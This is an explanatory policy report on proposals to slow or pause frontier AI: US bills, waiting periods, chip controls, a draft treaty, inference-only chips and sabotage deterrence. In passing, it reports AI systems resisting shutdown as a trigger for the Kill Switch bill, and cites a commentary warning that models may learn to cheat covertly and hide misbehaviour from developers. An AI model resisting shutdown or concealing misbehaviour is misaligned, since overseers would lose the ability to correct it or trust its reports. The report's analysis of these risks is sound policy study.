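Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act is mainly about models already in use, though it is easily confused with the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident such as the system resisting shutdown or causing ten deaths, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would have to preserve the weights. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch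 Bill* (2026). The July attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

Bernie Sanders has gone furthest, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The sponsors' summary defined superintelligence by what a system can do, including matching human cognitive performance (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). Officials would still need a way to judge whether a training run would produce such a system before it started.

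None of these bills is law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had published a summary but no full text. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors must reintroduce it.

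The rewrite would let states keep stricter laws. That matters for licensing, because the July text would stop states from requiring developers to get an outside assessor's approval to train a model, when the requirement is meant to limit catastrophic risk.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and resists anything that might hold the industry back. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need votes from about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

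### Slowing development by law

Amodei has asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, a milder measure than a power to halt training. This is a longer version of Anthropic's own 14-day rule, and as a law it would also bind the company's American rivals.

Older models could keep helping, so the delay would again be shorter than the wait. If the new model lets researchers work *g* times as fast as the old one did, then a wait of *W* days delays their work by

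*W*(1 − 1/*g*).

With *g* at 1.5, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays progress by 20 to 30 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by less than five. If *g* rises to 3, the longer wait delays progress by 40 to 60 days. The rule therefore has more effect as AI takes over more of the research, which is when people worried about runaway progress most want a delay. The rule would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would need to know which model had helped with which research inside a private company.

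Fist and Khan, writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, propose that developers shift resources when they cross set thresholds for automated AI research. The effect would depend on how much they had to shift, and where. If a company moved 30% of its research compute from capabilities to safety, and progress on capabilities fell by the same proportion, seven months of capabilities work would take ten. Safety researchers would get more time, as they would under an order to stop, and also more compute.

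The thresholds need a measure of automation that a company can't easily adjust to suit itself. OpenAI made its own estimate of its agents' work, and METR's estimate for Anthropic relied on access that Anthropic chose to give. Trahan's rewrite would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, so it could supply part of what the Institute for Progress plan needs.

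### Misuse, competition and late warnings

The June letter is a good reason to worry about giving politicians more power over AI companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same official who sent it could stop a company's research as well as its sales. The bill does require written reasons, a hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, and notice to Congress within three days. These safeguards improve on the June letter, which gave little explanation. But the secretary could choose the officer who conducts the hearing, and courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A provisional order could last 45 days, two and a half times as long as the June restrictions.

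The secretary could just as plausibly fail to issue an order when one is needed. The secretary "may" issue one but never has to, and a president who thinks the danger is a hoax is unlikely to appoint someone eager to use the power.

Critics also expect regulation to protect the largest companies. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) warned of serious harm to competition. It quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, on the risk of "a sort of false baseline of safety", meaning that companies would meet the government's standard and then stop trying to do better. The article was about the kill switch bill, but the concern applies equally to the FRONTIER Act's audits.

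The FRONTIER Act limits the burden on small companies by requiring annual audits only of developers that have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Continuous outside assessment begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. These thresholds address much of the complaint about paperwork, but they do less about waiting periods, which could protect the leader by making a challenger with a better new model wait before using it to catch up.

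The hardest problem for emergency powers is that evidence of danger may come only after a model has been trained. The FRONTIER Act would allow action on a forecast. It would also give licensed assessors access to the largest developers' records at any time and require them to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. Still, a secretary would need strong evidence to persuade a court that a half-trained model was about to contribute to dozens of deaths.

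That evidence may become harder to find. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, argues that today's misaligned models cheat openly because of how developers train them, and that this could change. Developers can train against only the misbehaviour they detect, so they may end up with models that hide it better. Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are already harder to oversee. If assessors find the warning signs only once the model is finished, an order can still restrict its use, but the weights will already exist.

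## Could controls on AI chips stop training worldwide?

A government can stop only the companies it has authority over. To stop frontier training everywhere, governments would have to control something that every developer needs and few companies can make, and AI chips fit that description best. Chip controls could probably hold back frontier training for years if the United States and China both agreed and inspectors found most of the chips already in use. Neither has agreed, and the tools that would let ordinary AI services keep running during a halt are mostly unfinished.

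### Why chips are the usual point of control

Chips are physical objects, so they are harder to copy and hide than weights and methods, and frontier training takes a great many of them. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* points out that datacentres of that size are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling.

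Very few companies can make AI chips or the machines used to produce them. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday note in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes many of the advanced processors that other firms design.

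The supply of AI chips is narrowest at two later steps: advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). A limit on packaging or high-bandwidth memory would therefore mainly affect AI, while a limit on advanced logic would also affect phones and laptops.

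China is the country most likely to escape these controls. It has a large industry for older chips but remains constrained in several advanced types, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Fithian says Chinese firms can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still need foreign components. The control should weaken as China replaces those components.

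### Which controls are ready

In 2025, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis graded the technology for each control. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means that real-world use needs significant effort, and "low" means that no working prototype exists.

| Readiness in 2025 | Controls |
|---|---|
| High | Tracking shipments; inspecting datacentres; limiting or cutting off chips at the datacentre; spotting new chip factories; verifiably closing factories |
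| Medium | Moving chips into registered datacentres; restricting chipmaking equipment and materials; inspecting working factories; inference-only chips |
| Low | Chips that report their location; limits built into chips; monitoring by software; controls on personal computers |

With existing technology, inspectors could count the chips in a datacentre and cut them off. They couldn't yet let the datacentre keep running and be confident that nobody was using it to train a new model.

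Governments have used export limits more than any other control on AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The historian Chris Miller, quoted in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, traces the policy to the National Security Council's conclusion that such chips "would drive progress in artificial intelligence". The limits have probably helped keep China behind. Fithian says the whole country has less AI hardware than OpenAI. But export limits leave companies in the exporting country free to train, so they can slow one side without stopping training worldwide.

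The controls also stop working well once a chip has been sold. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business, accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. According to *5G CATS* (2026), investigators in such cases worked months or years afterwards from shipping and payment records, because the chips sent back no information.

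Manufacturers can easily record where they send each new chip, but verifying its location later is much harder. *5G CATS* proposes to authorise chips over 5G mobile networks. The Chip Security Act, a bill Rep. Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported chips (cited in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). As of November 2026, *5G CATS* still described US controls as covering only sales, so no mandate has made Barnett and colleagues' low rating for this control outdated.

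Once an authority knows where the chips are, it can send inspectors. Barnett and colleagues distinguish occasional visits to count chips from permanent monitoring by resident inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras. Inspectors could also limit the connections between servers. A large training run needs its chips to exchange results constantly, so slow connections would hamper it more than they would hamper most inference.

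Hardware-enabled mechanisms build the restriction into the chip. With offline licensing, for example, a chip runs only while it holds a valid licence, and an authority can disable it by not renewing the licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combines such licences with chip tracking, caps on training compute and locks that restrict chips to approved models. It calls the combination a "Compute Pause Button".

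Engineers have added to the designs since then. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) studies ways to slow a chip down, and cites designs for embedded off-switches and for licensing through firmware, the software built into a device. Firmware might be quicker to introduce because a manufacturer can change it without redesigning the chip, but it is easier to tamper with than circuitry. These designs are progress, but most installed chips won't have an off-switch unless somebody replaces them. Foreign buyers also have a reason to refuse chips that the US government can turn off.

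### Telling training from inference

The most useful missing tool is a reliable way to check that a datacentre is only running existing models. For example, inspectors could rerun a random sample of the requests that the operator reports handling and compare the answers. But an operator can cheat by handling real requests on some chips while training on others, or by hiding training data in the traffic between them.

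*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets out three standards, any one of which would persuade its author that such checks would slow training substantially with current methods:

- The operator proves that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the computation.
- The operator wipes the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy the unfinished results of a hidden training run.
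- Inspectors recompute enough of the output to leave less than 0.01% of its capacity for hidden messages.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of them. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) supports the research but warns against making it the main technical and political bet. The alternative is to check that training itself stays within agreed limits, which would let some training continue but which Lui regards as arguably harder.

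Until such tools work, an authority has to choose between shutting chips down to be certain no one is cheating and accepting some risk of cheating to keep AI services running. Three proposals for a lasting halt handle this choice differently.

### The draft international agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. The coalition would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need its approval, and it would monitor them. Smaller runs would need no permission.

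The ban is very strict by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the agreement would forbid training it from scratch. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and because better methods would make a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations more capable every year.

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each one does 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, roughly half its maximum in standard training, the time needed for a run is

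time = operations ÷ (16 × 5 × 10<sup>14</sup>).

That comes to about two weeks for 10<sup>22</sup> operations and four years for 10<sup>24</sup>. The largest unmonitored cluster could therefore complete a run that should have had approval, but it would take years to reach the banned scale unless its owner linked it with others.

Large datacentres would need much closer monitoring. A cluster of 100,000 newer chips, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, would pass the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in under three hours. Inspections twice a year could not prevent that, so the draft gives inspectors continuous physical access at first, while the coalition develops tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that could allow more uses with fewer inspections.

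Other proposals would allow far more training. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives the example of a halt with a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousand times higher. The hypothetical cluster above would do 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in five months, so Aguirre's limit is now close to the frontier. A high limit is easier to accept and to police, but it leaves less room for error. *AI breakout time* borrows an idea from nuclear policy to argue that the higher the threshold for a pause, the less time a cheat needs to get from that threshold to dangerous capabilities.

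The draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make cheating easier to hide. Officials would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and other means. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, since a researcher can develop a better training method on a few chips and pass it on in a conversation. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of both a ban on selected research and the surveillance of researchers as medium. But without some limit on research, people could keep making the permitted training runs more dangerous.

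The coalition would respond to violations with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt a superintelligence project if necessary. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher says this disruption could include destroying infrastructure.

### A moratorium on making chips

Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler plan, which is to stop making new AI chips worldwide. Rival states would only have to confirm that a few dozen very large factories were not producing cutting-edge chips, and each could do so independently, using satellite images and records of electricity use. Nobody would need to know what any chip was calculating. *We need a hardware moratorium now* gives another reason to limit hardware. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can remove its safety training at almost no cost, and no known technique prevents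 this. The post also argues that the gap between public models and the frontier is too small to offer much protection.

The benefit of chip controls depends on acting early. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. A moratorium that began then would have blocked 99% of the computing power expected in 2030. If growth has followed the two-year forecast, there is now over five times as much computing power as in mid-2025, so a moratorium today would block about 94% of the 2030 total. But the computing power that already exists is enough to train some dangerous models. OpenAI used some of it to train Astra, which it assigned its highest level for cyberattack capability.

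The moratorium's designers argue that it could delay dangerous AI by decades even without control of existing chips or limits on research. That now looks optimistic, because their argument allowed that the hardware for dangerous AI might not have been built yet, which was more plausible before Astra. A moratorium could still keep much more capable models out of reach, as long as better methods didn't make up for the missing chips.

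Closing every advanced logic factory would be easy to verify but would stop the production of many phones and computers. Restricting only AI packaging and high-bandwidth memory would spare most of that production, but inspectors would then have to monitor factories that were still working. Barnett and colleagues rate this kind of monitoring as medium rather than high in readiness. Evasion would be slow in either case, because new manufacturing plants take years to build.

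So far, American politicians have proposed something narrower. A bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. It would not close foreign chip factories, which could sell to other countries. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, argues for targeting the chips instead.

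### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", which would stop production of chips that can train frontier models but allow chips that can only run existing ones. Fithian and his co-author Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, explained the plan to Nautilus. They also described it in an article with the Berkeley economist Barry Eichengreen, published in English in Mint.

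Inference-only chips are possible because training requires extra calculations. During inference, data passes through the model in one direction, from the question to the answer. Training also requires calculations in the opposite direction, to work out how each weight should change. A chip that performs those calculations badly, or that can't change the model's weights at all, is of little use for training. Holliday says manufacturers could also make the chips run only models that had passed safety tests.

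The plan would take effect in stages:

1. Governments stop the production of training-capable chips.
2. Officials register the existing ones and check that their owners use them only for inference.
3. Factories increase production of inference-only chips.
4. Owners retire the old chips as replacements arrive.

Some training-capable chips could remain in what the designers call scientific preserves, where researchers would use them openly under international supervision.

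Replacing the old chips could be quick once the new ones are in production. The world's stock of AI computing power doubles about every seven months at the growth rate cited for 2025, which is tenfold in two years. If factories could make inference-only chips at the same pace, they would match the existing stock in about seven months. Design and preparation would take longer, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates one to four years before suitable chips are feasible.

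Other measures would have to cover the gap. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, submit to independent audits, and devote no more than 15% of that power to improving capabilities. They roughly estimate that starting this in January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year. They consider that insufficient alone and would use the year to set up something more durable, such as the draft treaty above.

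Eichengreen and his co-authors expect the hardwired pause to last a decade or more, mainly because breaking it would require cheating on such a large scale. They say a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go significantly beyond Astra, and would have to convince the world that those chips were doing something else. Fewer chips would be available as the old ones disappeared, and building a secret supply chain would be extremely difficult.

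Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends on training methods not improving too quickly. If better methods halved the number of chips needed each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 after ten years. The controls would then be hard to sustain for a decade unless nearly all the old chips were gone and governments had also dealt with consumer graphics cards, which can train models too.

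### Could someone train on an inference-only chip?

Current inference chips are a poor guide to how well this would work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that some, such as Amazon's Inferentia, could probably be adapted for training with little effort. Others may be unsuitable for training because they perform operations in a fixed order. The report predicts that determined users would put substantial effort into getting around limits on training, so new chips would have to be deliberately designed to be bad at it.

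*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) shows that generating text takes a lot of memory and little arithmetic, while GPUs have the opposite balance. A chip with much less arithmetic power could therefore answer questions well and still be slow at training.

But before a model can generate text, it has to process the user's prompt, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how Nvidia now combines GPUs for processing prompts with specialised chips for generating text, while other companies sell similar combinations. Hardware sold for inference therefore often includes chips that can train models. To remove those chips, designers would need a powerful prompt processor that can't be used for training, which is a harder engineering problem than leaving out arithmetic capacity.

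The most secure option is to build one model permanently into the chip. Taalas, a Canadian startup, has done this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the weights are etched into the circuitry of the company's HC1 chip, so users can't replace them with another model's. Taalas claims the chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, though nobody had published an independent test when the article appeared.

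A frontier model would need many such chips. The largest K2 model mentioned earlier takes up 758 gigabytes. At two bytes per weight, that is about 380 billion weights, about 47 times as many as the HC1 holds. Compressing a model to fit can also make it worse. *Exstill* (2026) estimates that the HC1's version of Llama, which has 8 billion weights, performs about as well as a model with 1.7 billion. That figure comes from the designers of a competing chip, but it is based on a loss of accuracy whose published confidence interval is well above zero.

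Even the HC1 isn't completely fixed, because it has some rewritable memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour. Someone could train an adapter on a few ordinary chips and load it onto the HC1. Adapters can correct faults but could also weaken a model's safeguards. A chip like this should prevent its owner from training a much stronger model, but it leaves some scope to misuse the model it contains.

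Inference-only chips could also speed up AI research. Holliday points out that an AI system couldn't use them to train its successor. But it could still use them to look for better training methods, and anyone with hidden training chips would benefit from what it found. The more capable the approved models are, the more the hardwired pause needs research limits like those in the draft treaty.

### Finding the chips already installed

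The draft treaty and the hardwired pause both depend on a good count of existing chips. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity use, short-notice inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Fithian adds tax records. An American business that spends $10 million on computers will normally declare the purchase to claim a large tax deduction.

Tax records would work well for companies but not for a government hiding its own chips. Fithian answers that inspectors don't need to find every chip, because a small hidden stock can't advance the frontier. This is a good reply as long as frontier training requires enormous clusters. But Eichengreen and colleagues accept that countries might abandon the pause if the count missed too many chips.

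The count also matters more if dangerous models already exist. *The Closing Window* (2026), which proposes a similar system of monitored datacentres, would allow unrestricted inference on current models on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If models became that dangerous, authorities would have to monitor even small clusters that could run them. Acting before such models are trained is meant to avoid this problem.

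Growth in computing power is another problem for any pause that lets chip production continue. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy research group. Under Plan A, the United States and China would make an agreement in 2029, pause when AI reached the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. Even if both complied at first, computing power would keep growing during the five-year pause, so a country that started cheating late could catch up with the paused frontier faster than one that started early. A moratorium on chip production would stop this growth. The hardwired pause would let total computing power grow, but not the part that is useful for training.

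### What ordinary users would lose

Tracking and monitoring alone might be cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, and notes that the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year. That is nearly 3% a month, so users would wait perhaps one or two months longer for the same price. The guess is not based on a detailed costing, and it does not apply to a ban on chip production.

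A moratorium would be much more disruptive. Hospitals, businesses and researchers would have to share the existing chips, and every chip that failed would reduce the supply. Better software could still get more out of those chips, unless limits on research prevented that too. The draft treaty restricts the use of current models less, but it would require a university or startup with more than 16 H100s to put them in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, damage to industry and financial markets, possible leaks of sensitive information and some risk of authoritarian abuse. They consider these smaller than the risks of a race.

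The hardwired pause would be best for people who mainly want to use existing AI, because chip production could continue and answers might become faster and cheaper. Eichengreen and his co-authors argue that a pause would also make chips like the HC1 more commercially attractive, because their built-in models would remain among the best available instead of soon becoming outdated, as they do now.

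But users would have to put up with that model's faults. Taalas expects to need about two months to produce a chip for a new model, and replacing a large number of chips would take longer. An adapter could correct some problems in the meantime. If researchers found a serious flaw that an adapter couldn't fix, operators would have to keep running the faulty model or suspend the service.

Companies whose models were approved before the pause could also face very little competition, since nobody could train a better one. Mint reproduces the designers' warning that these companies could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators limited their market power. The designers propose scientific preserves to partly compensate researchers, but a startup that wanted to sell a new frontier model would have no such exemption.

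### Would the United States and China agree?

The draft treaty needs the consent of both the United States and China. Its designers estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years before someone in another country caught up. If both governments back the treaty, the designers expect nearly all other states to join, partly for the benefits on offer and partly under pressure.

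The hardwired pause also assumes that both countries want to stop. Holliday says the United States could pause alone for a while, which might interest China in doing the same, but he and his colleagues study a ten-year pause that both countries join. They don't assume that the two governments trust each other, so each would stop only if it could verify that the other had stopped. This is another reason the unfinished monitoring tools matter so much.

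Barnett and colleagues think a single state could impose a moratorium on chip production as a last resort. That would be much easier with help from allies, because the most important companies are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Germany and elsewhere. Fithian thinks outsiders could greatly slow a superpower that was determined to continue, but that imposing a pause on it would be far harder than agreeing on one with it. China could respond by spending more on its own chip industry, which would make later controls less effective.

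A country that acts alone could increase the danger. In one calibration of the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, two domestic rules reduce the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the global chance, because the second-place country keeps racing. Although this is only a model's result, it is a good reason to judge a national restriction by its effect on global risk.

The Washington Free Beacon doubts that a treaty would help. Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear powers, and the Free Beacon credits American protection with keeping others from doing so. Eichengreen and his co-authors, by contrast, think the nuclear record shows that an agreement is worth trying. The Free Beacon's argument works better as a warning about enforcement than as a case against all treaties, because more countries might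 have acquired nuclear weapons without the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Berkeley authors' main reply is that the two countries would be in a repeated game, meaning that they would keep dealing with each other after any act of cheating. Let *G* be what a country gains by cheating, *p* the chance that the other side detects it in time, and *L* what the cheat loses if the agreement collapses. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

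*G* < *p* × *L*.

If a country would gain 10 units of benefit from cheating and lose 40 if the agreement collapsed, inspectors would need more than a 25% chance of catching it in time to deter it. Better monitoring raises that chance. But a government might believe that superintelligence would let it dominate its rival permanently. It would then expect a huge gain from cheating and no later punishment, so no realistic level of monitoring would deter it. A government that expected superintelligence to escape its control would see much less to gain.

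Detecting a violation helps only if the other side can respond before the secret project succeeds. Sanctions and export controls may take years to work, while a large cluster can train a frontier model in months. The draft treaty therefore also allows its members to disrupt a project directly.

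## Would states sabotage a rival's AI project, and would the threat deter one?

A state doesn't need a treaty to disrupt a foreign AI project. It could act alone and in secret, or threaten to act and hope the rival stops. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, argued that countries in a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as David Abecassis recalls in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a theory of deterrence by sabotage called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argued that any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which gives it a reason not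 to try.

Some sabotage seems likely if governments believe a rival is close to superintelligence. The threat of sabotage is much less likely to make anyone stop, because neither side could be sure what the other was doing, or that an attack would do more than delay a project.

### Why a rival's superintelligence could look like a threat to survival

The argument starts from the premise that the only state with superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than other countries could counter them, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to MAIM's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that promises of good behaviour wouldn't help. Russia, for example, wouldn't be reassured if the United States promised to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

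They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. This could turn a small lead into an enormous one. It could also leave nobody in control of the result, so even a country's allies would have reason to object.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that such a gap would open. They put China only about six months behind the United States, and think that China could probably steal a leading model and that nuclear powers could protect their forces well enough to retaliate. But a six-month lead matters more when progress is faster. If automated research went ten times as fast as today's, that lead would equal five years of progress at the present pace.

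Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence is an open question. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's way indefinitely, across every form of power. To gain one over a nuclear power, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which is technically very difficult. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with Rodriguez, say the answer depends entirely on whether AI will give states the capabilities to do this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon argues countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence.

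A government might attack anyway, because it would act on its fears without a settled answer. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quicker to attack in a crisis.

### The escalation ladder

Under MAIM, a state would respond to a threatening project in steps:

1. It spies on the project.
2. It interferes covertly to slow the work.
3. It mounts cyberattacks without hiding that it is doing so.
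4. It attacks datacentres physically.
5. It widens the conflict to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Abecassis, writing for himself and not for MIRI, thinks a ladder like this gives the rival a chance to back down at each step and lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure works before trying a harsher one.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also want states to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would tell each other how they would respond to particular developments, agree on which ones are unacceptable, and accept some inspection. They would build datacentres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals thought they were preparing a bid for dominance.

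That last measure is awkward because, as Barnett and Scher note, security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for a rival government to see the work and disrupt it. Developers have good reasons to make their security as strong as they can. Anthropic's new restricted clusters, for instance, are meant to stop thieves, but they presumably hinder foreign governments too.

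### Sabotage to gain time and threats to avoid it

A state can sabotage a project to slow it down, whether or not it also hopes to persuade the rival to stop. Barnett and Scher list precedents from nuclear history, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's weapons programme and cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's.

Suppose country A is 12 months from a dangerous capability and country B is 18 months from it. B secretly sets A back by 12 months, so A now finishes in month 24. B gets there first, in month 18, and the net delay is only six months, which was A's lead. If A finds out and sets B back by 12 months, B slips to month 30, so A finishes first, in month 24, and the net delay is 12 months. As with a pause by one company, sabotage by one side can't delay the capability by more than the leader's lead, but sabotage by both can.

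Abecassis has seen a similar pattern in tabletop exercises, where people play the governments and companies involved. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both projects continued at a slower pace. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or physical strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small. Real setbacks could be longer or shorter than those in the games, depending on what an attack destroyed and how quickly the victim replaced it.

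The aim of a deterrent threat is instead to make both countries hold back without any attack. If it works, the delay lasts for as long as both still believe the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the delay would last for some years, until states could move to limits they can verify, but they don't claim it could last forever.

Deterrence requires at least four things. Each side must be able to see the other's project, and both must know which acts would bring a response. The threat must be credible, and the damage must outweigh what a state hopes to gain by going ahead.

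### Can each side see the other's project?

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that MAIM's critical weakness is the difficulty of observing a rival's progress. Spies can count chips and datacentres, but new algorithms and better use of data may matter just as much. Senior US officials said that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built with much less infrastructure than American companies used, surprised them in January 2025. A breakthrough could also come too fast for intelligence agencies to interpret. China has to watch at least a dozen American labs that work on frontier models, often at several sites. The United States faces much tighter secrecy, although Chinese companies publish many of their models.

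Monitoring a rival's AI project can make matters worse. The access needed to follow the project's progress can also be used to steal its methods, so the rival can't easily tell whether a spy is there to monitor or to steal. Either government might also spread false information to make its own project look less advanced.

Arnold worries about mistakes in both directions. A government might miss a real bid for dominance, or it might see chips arriving for an ordinary cloud service and order an attack. Let *r* be the chance that the rival is really making a bid, *d* the chance of an alarm if it is, and *f* the chance of an alarm if it isn't. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

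*rd* ÷ (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

With invented figures of 5% for *r*, 90% for *d* and 10% for *f*, only 32% of alarms would be genuine, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times in three. If inspections reduced *f* to 1%, 83% would be genuine.

Leaders might not wait for better evidence, because missing a real bid for dominance could leave their country permanently under the other side's control. Arnold describes a possible spiral in which each government expects the other to attack as soon as it becomes suspicious, and so has a reason to attack first.

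Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say their proposals would improve visibility, because states under threat would have a strong reason to accept inspections. Abecassis had already called this circular. A government can't credibly threaten to punish an act it can't detect, but it needs the threat to get the inspections that would let it detect it. Espionage could provide a starting point, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, and inspections could follow. But states would then rely on threats most when their information was worst.

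### Which act would bring a response?

Hendrycks has suggested a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line. But automation arrives gradually. OpenAI estimates that its agents already do more work than its human researchers, and it isn't obvious at what point another country should object. Wildeford and Delaney compare this gradual progress to "salami slicing", where a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify a fight.

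An earlier line, banning progress towards automated research, would affect much ordinary development because, as Abecassis notes, a model trained to be a better programmer will probably be better at AI research as well. A foreign government would also have to judge from outside what a rival's next model will be able to do, which even the developers can't reliably predict.

If the line is set late, states have little time to react. As with a treaty, they must detect a violation and respond before the rival's project succeeds. If detection takes two months and the response takes one, the threat could work against a recursion that lasts a year but not one that lasts six weeks. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that a recursion would be too quick to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion lasting months to years, and that inspections would let states enforce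 earlier limits if it turned out to be faster.

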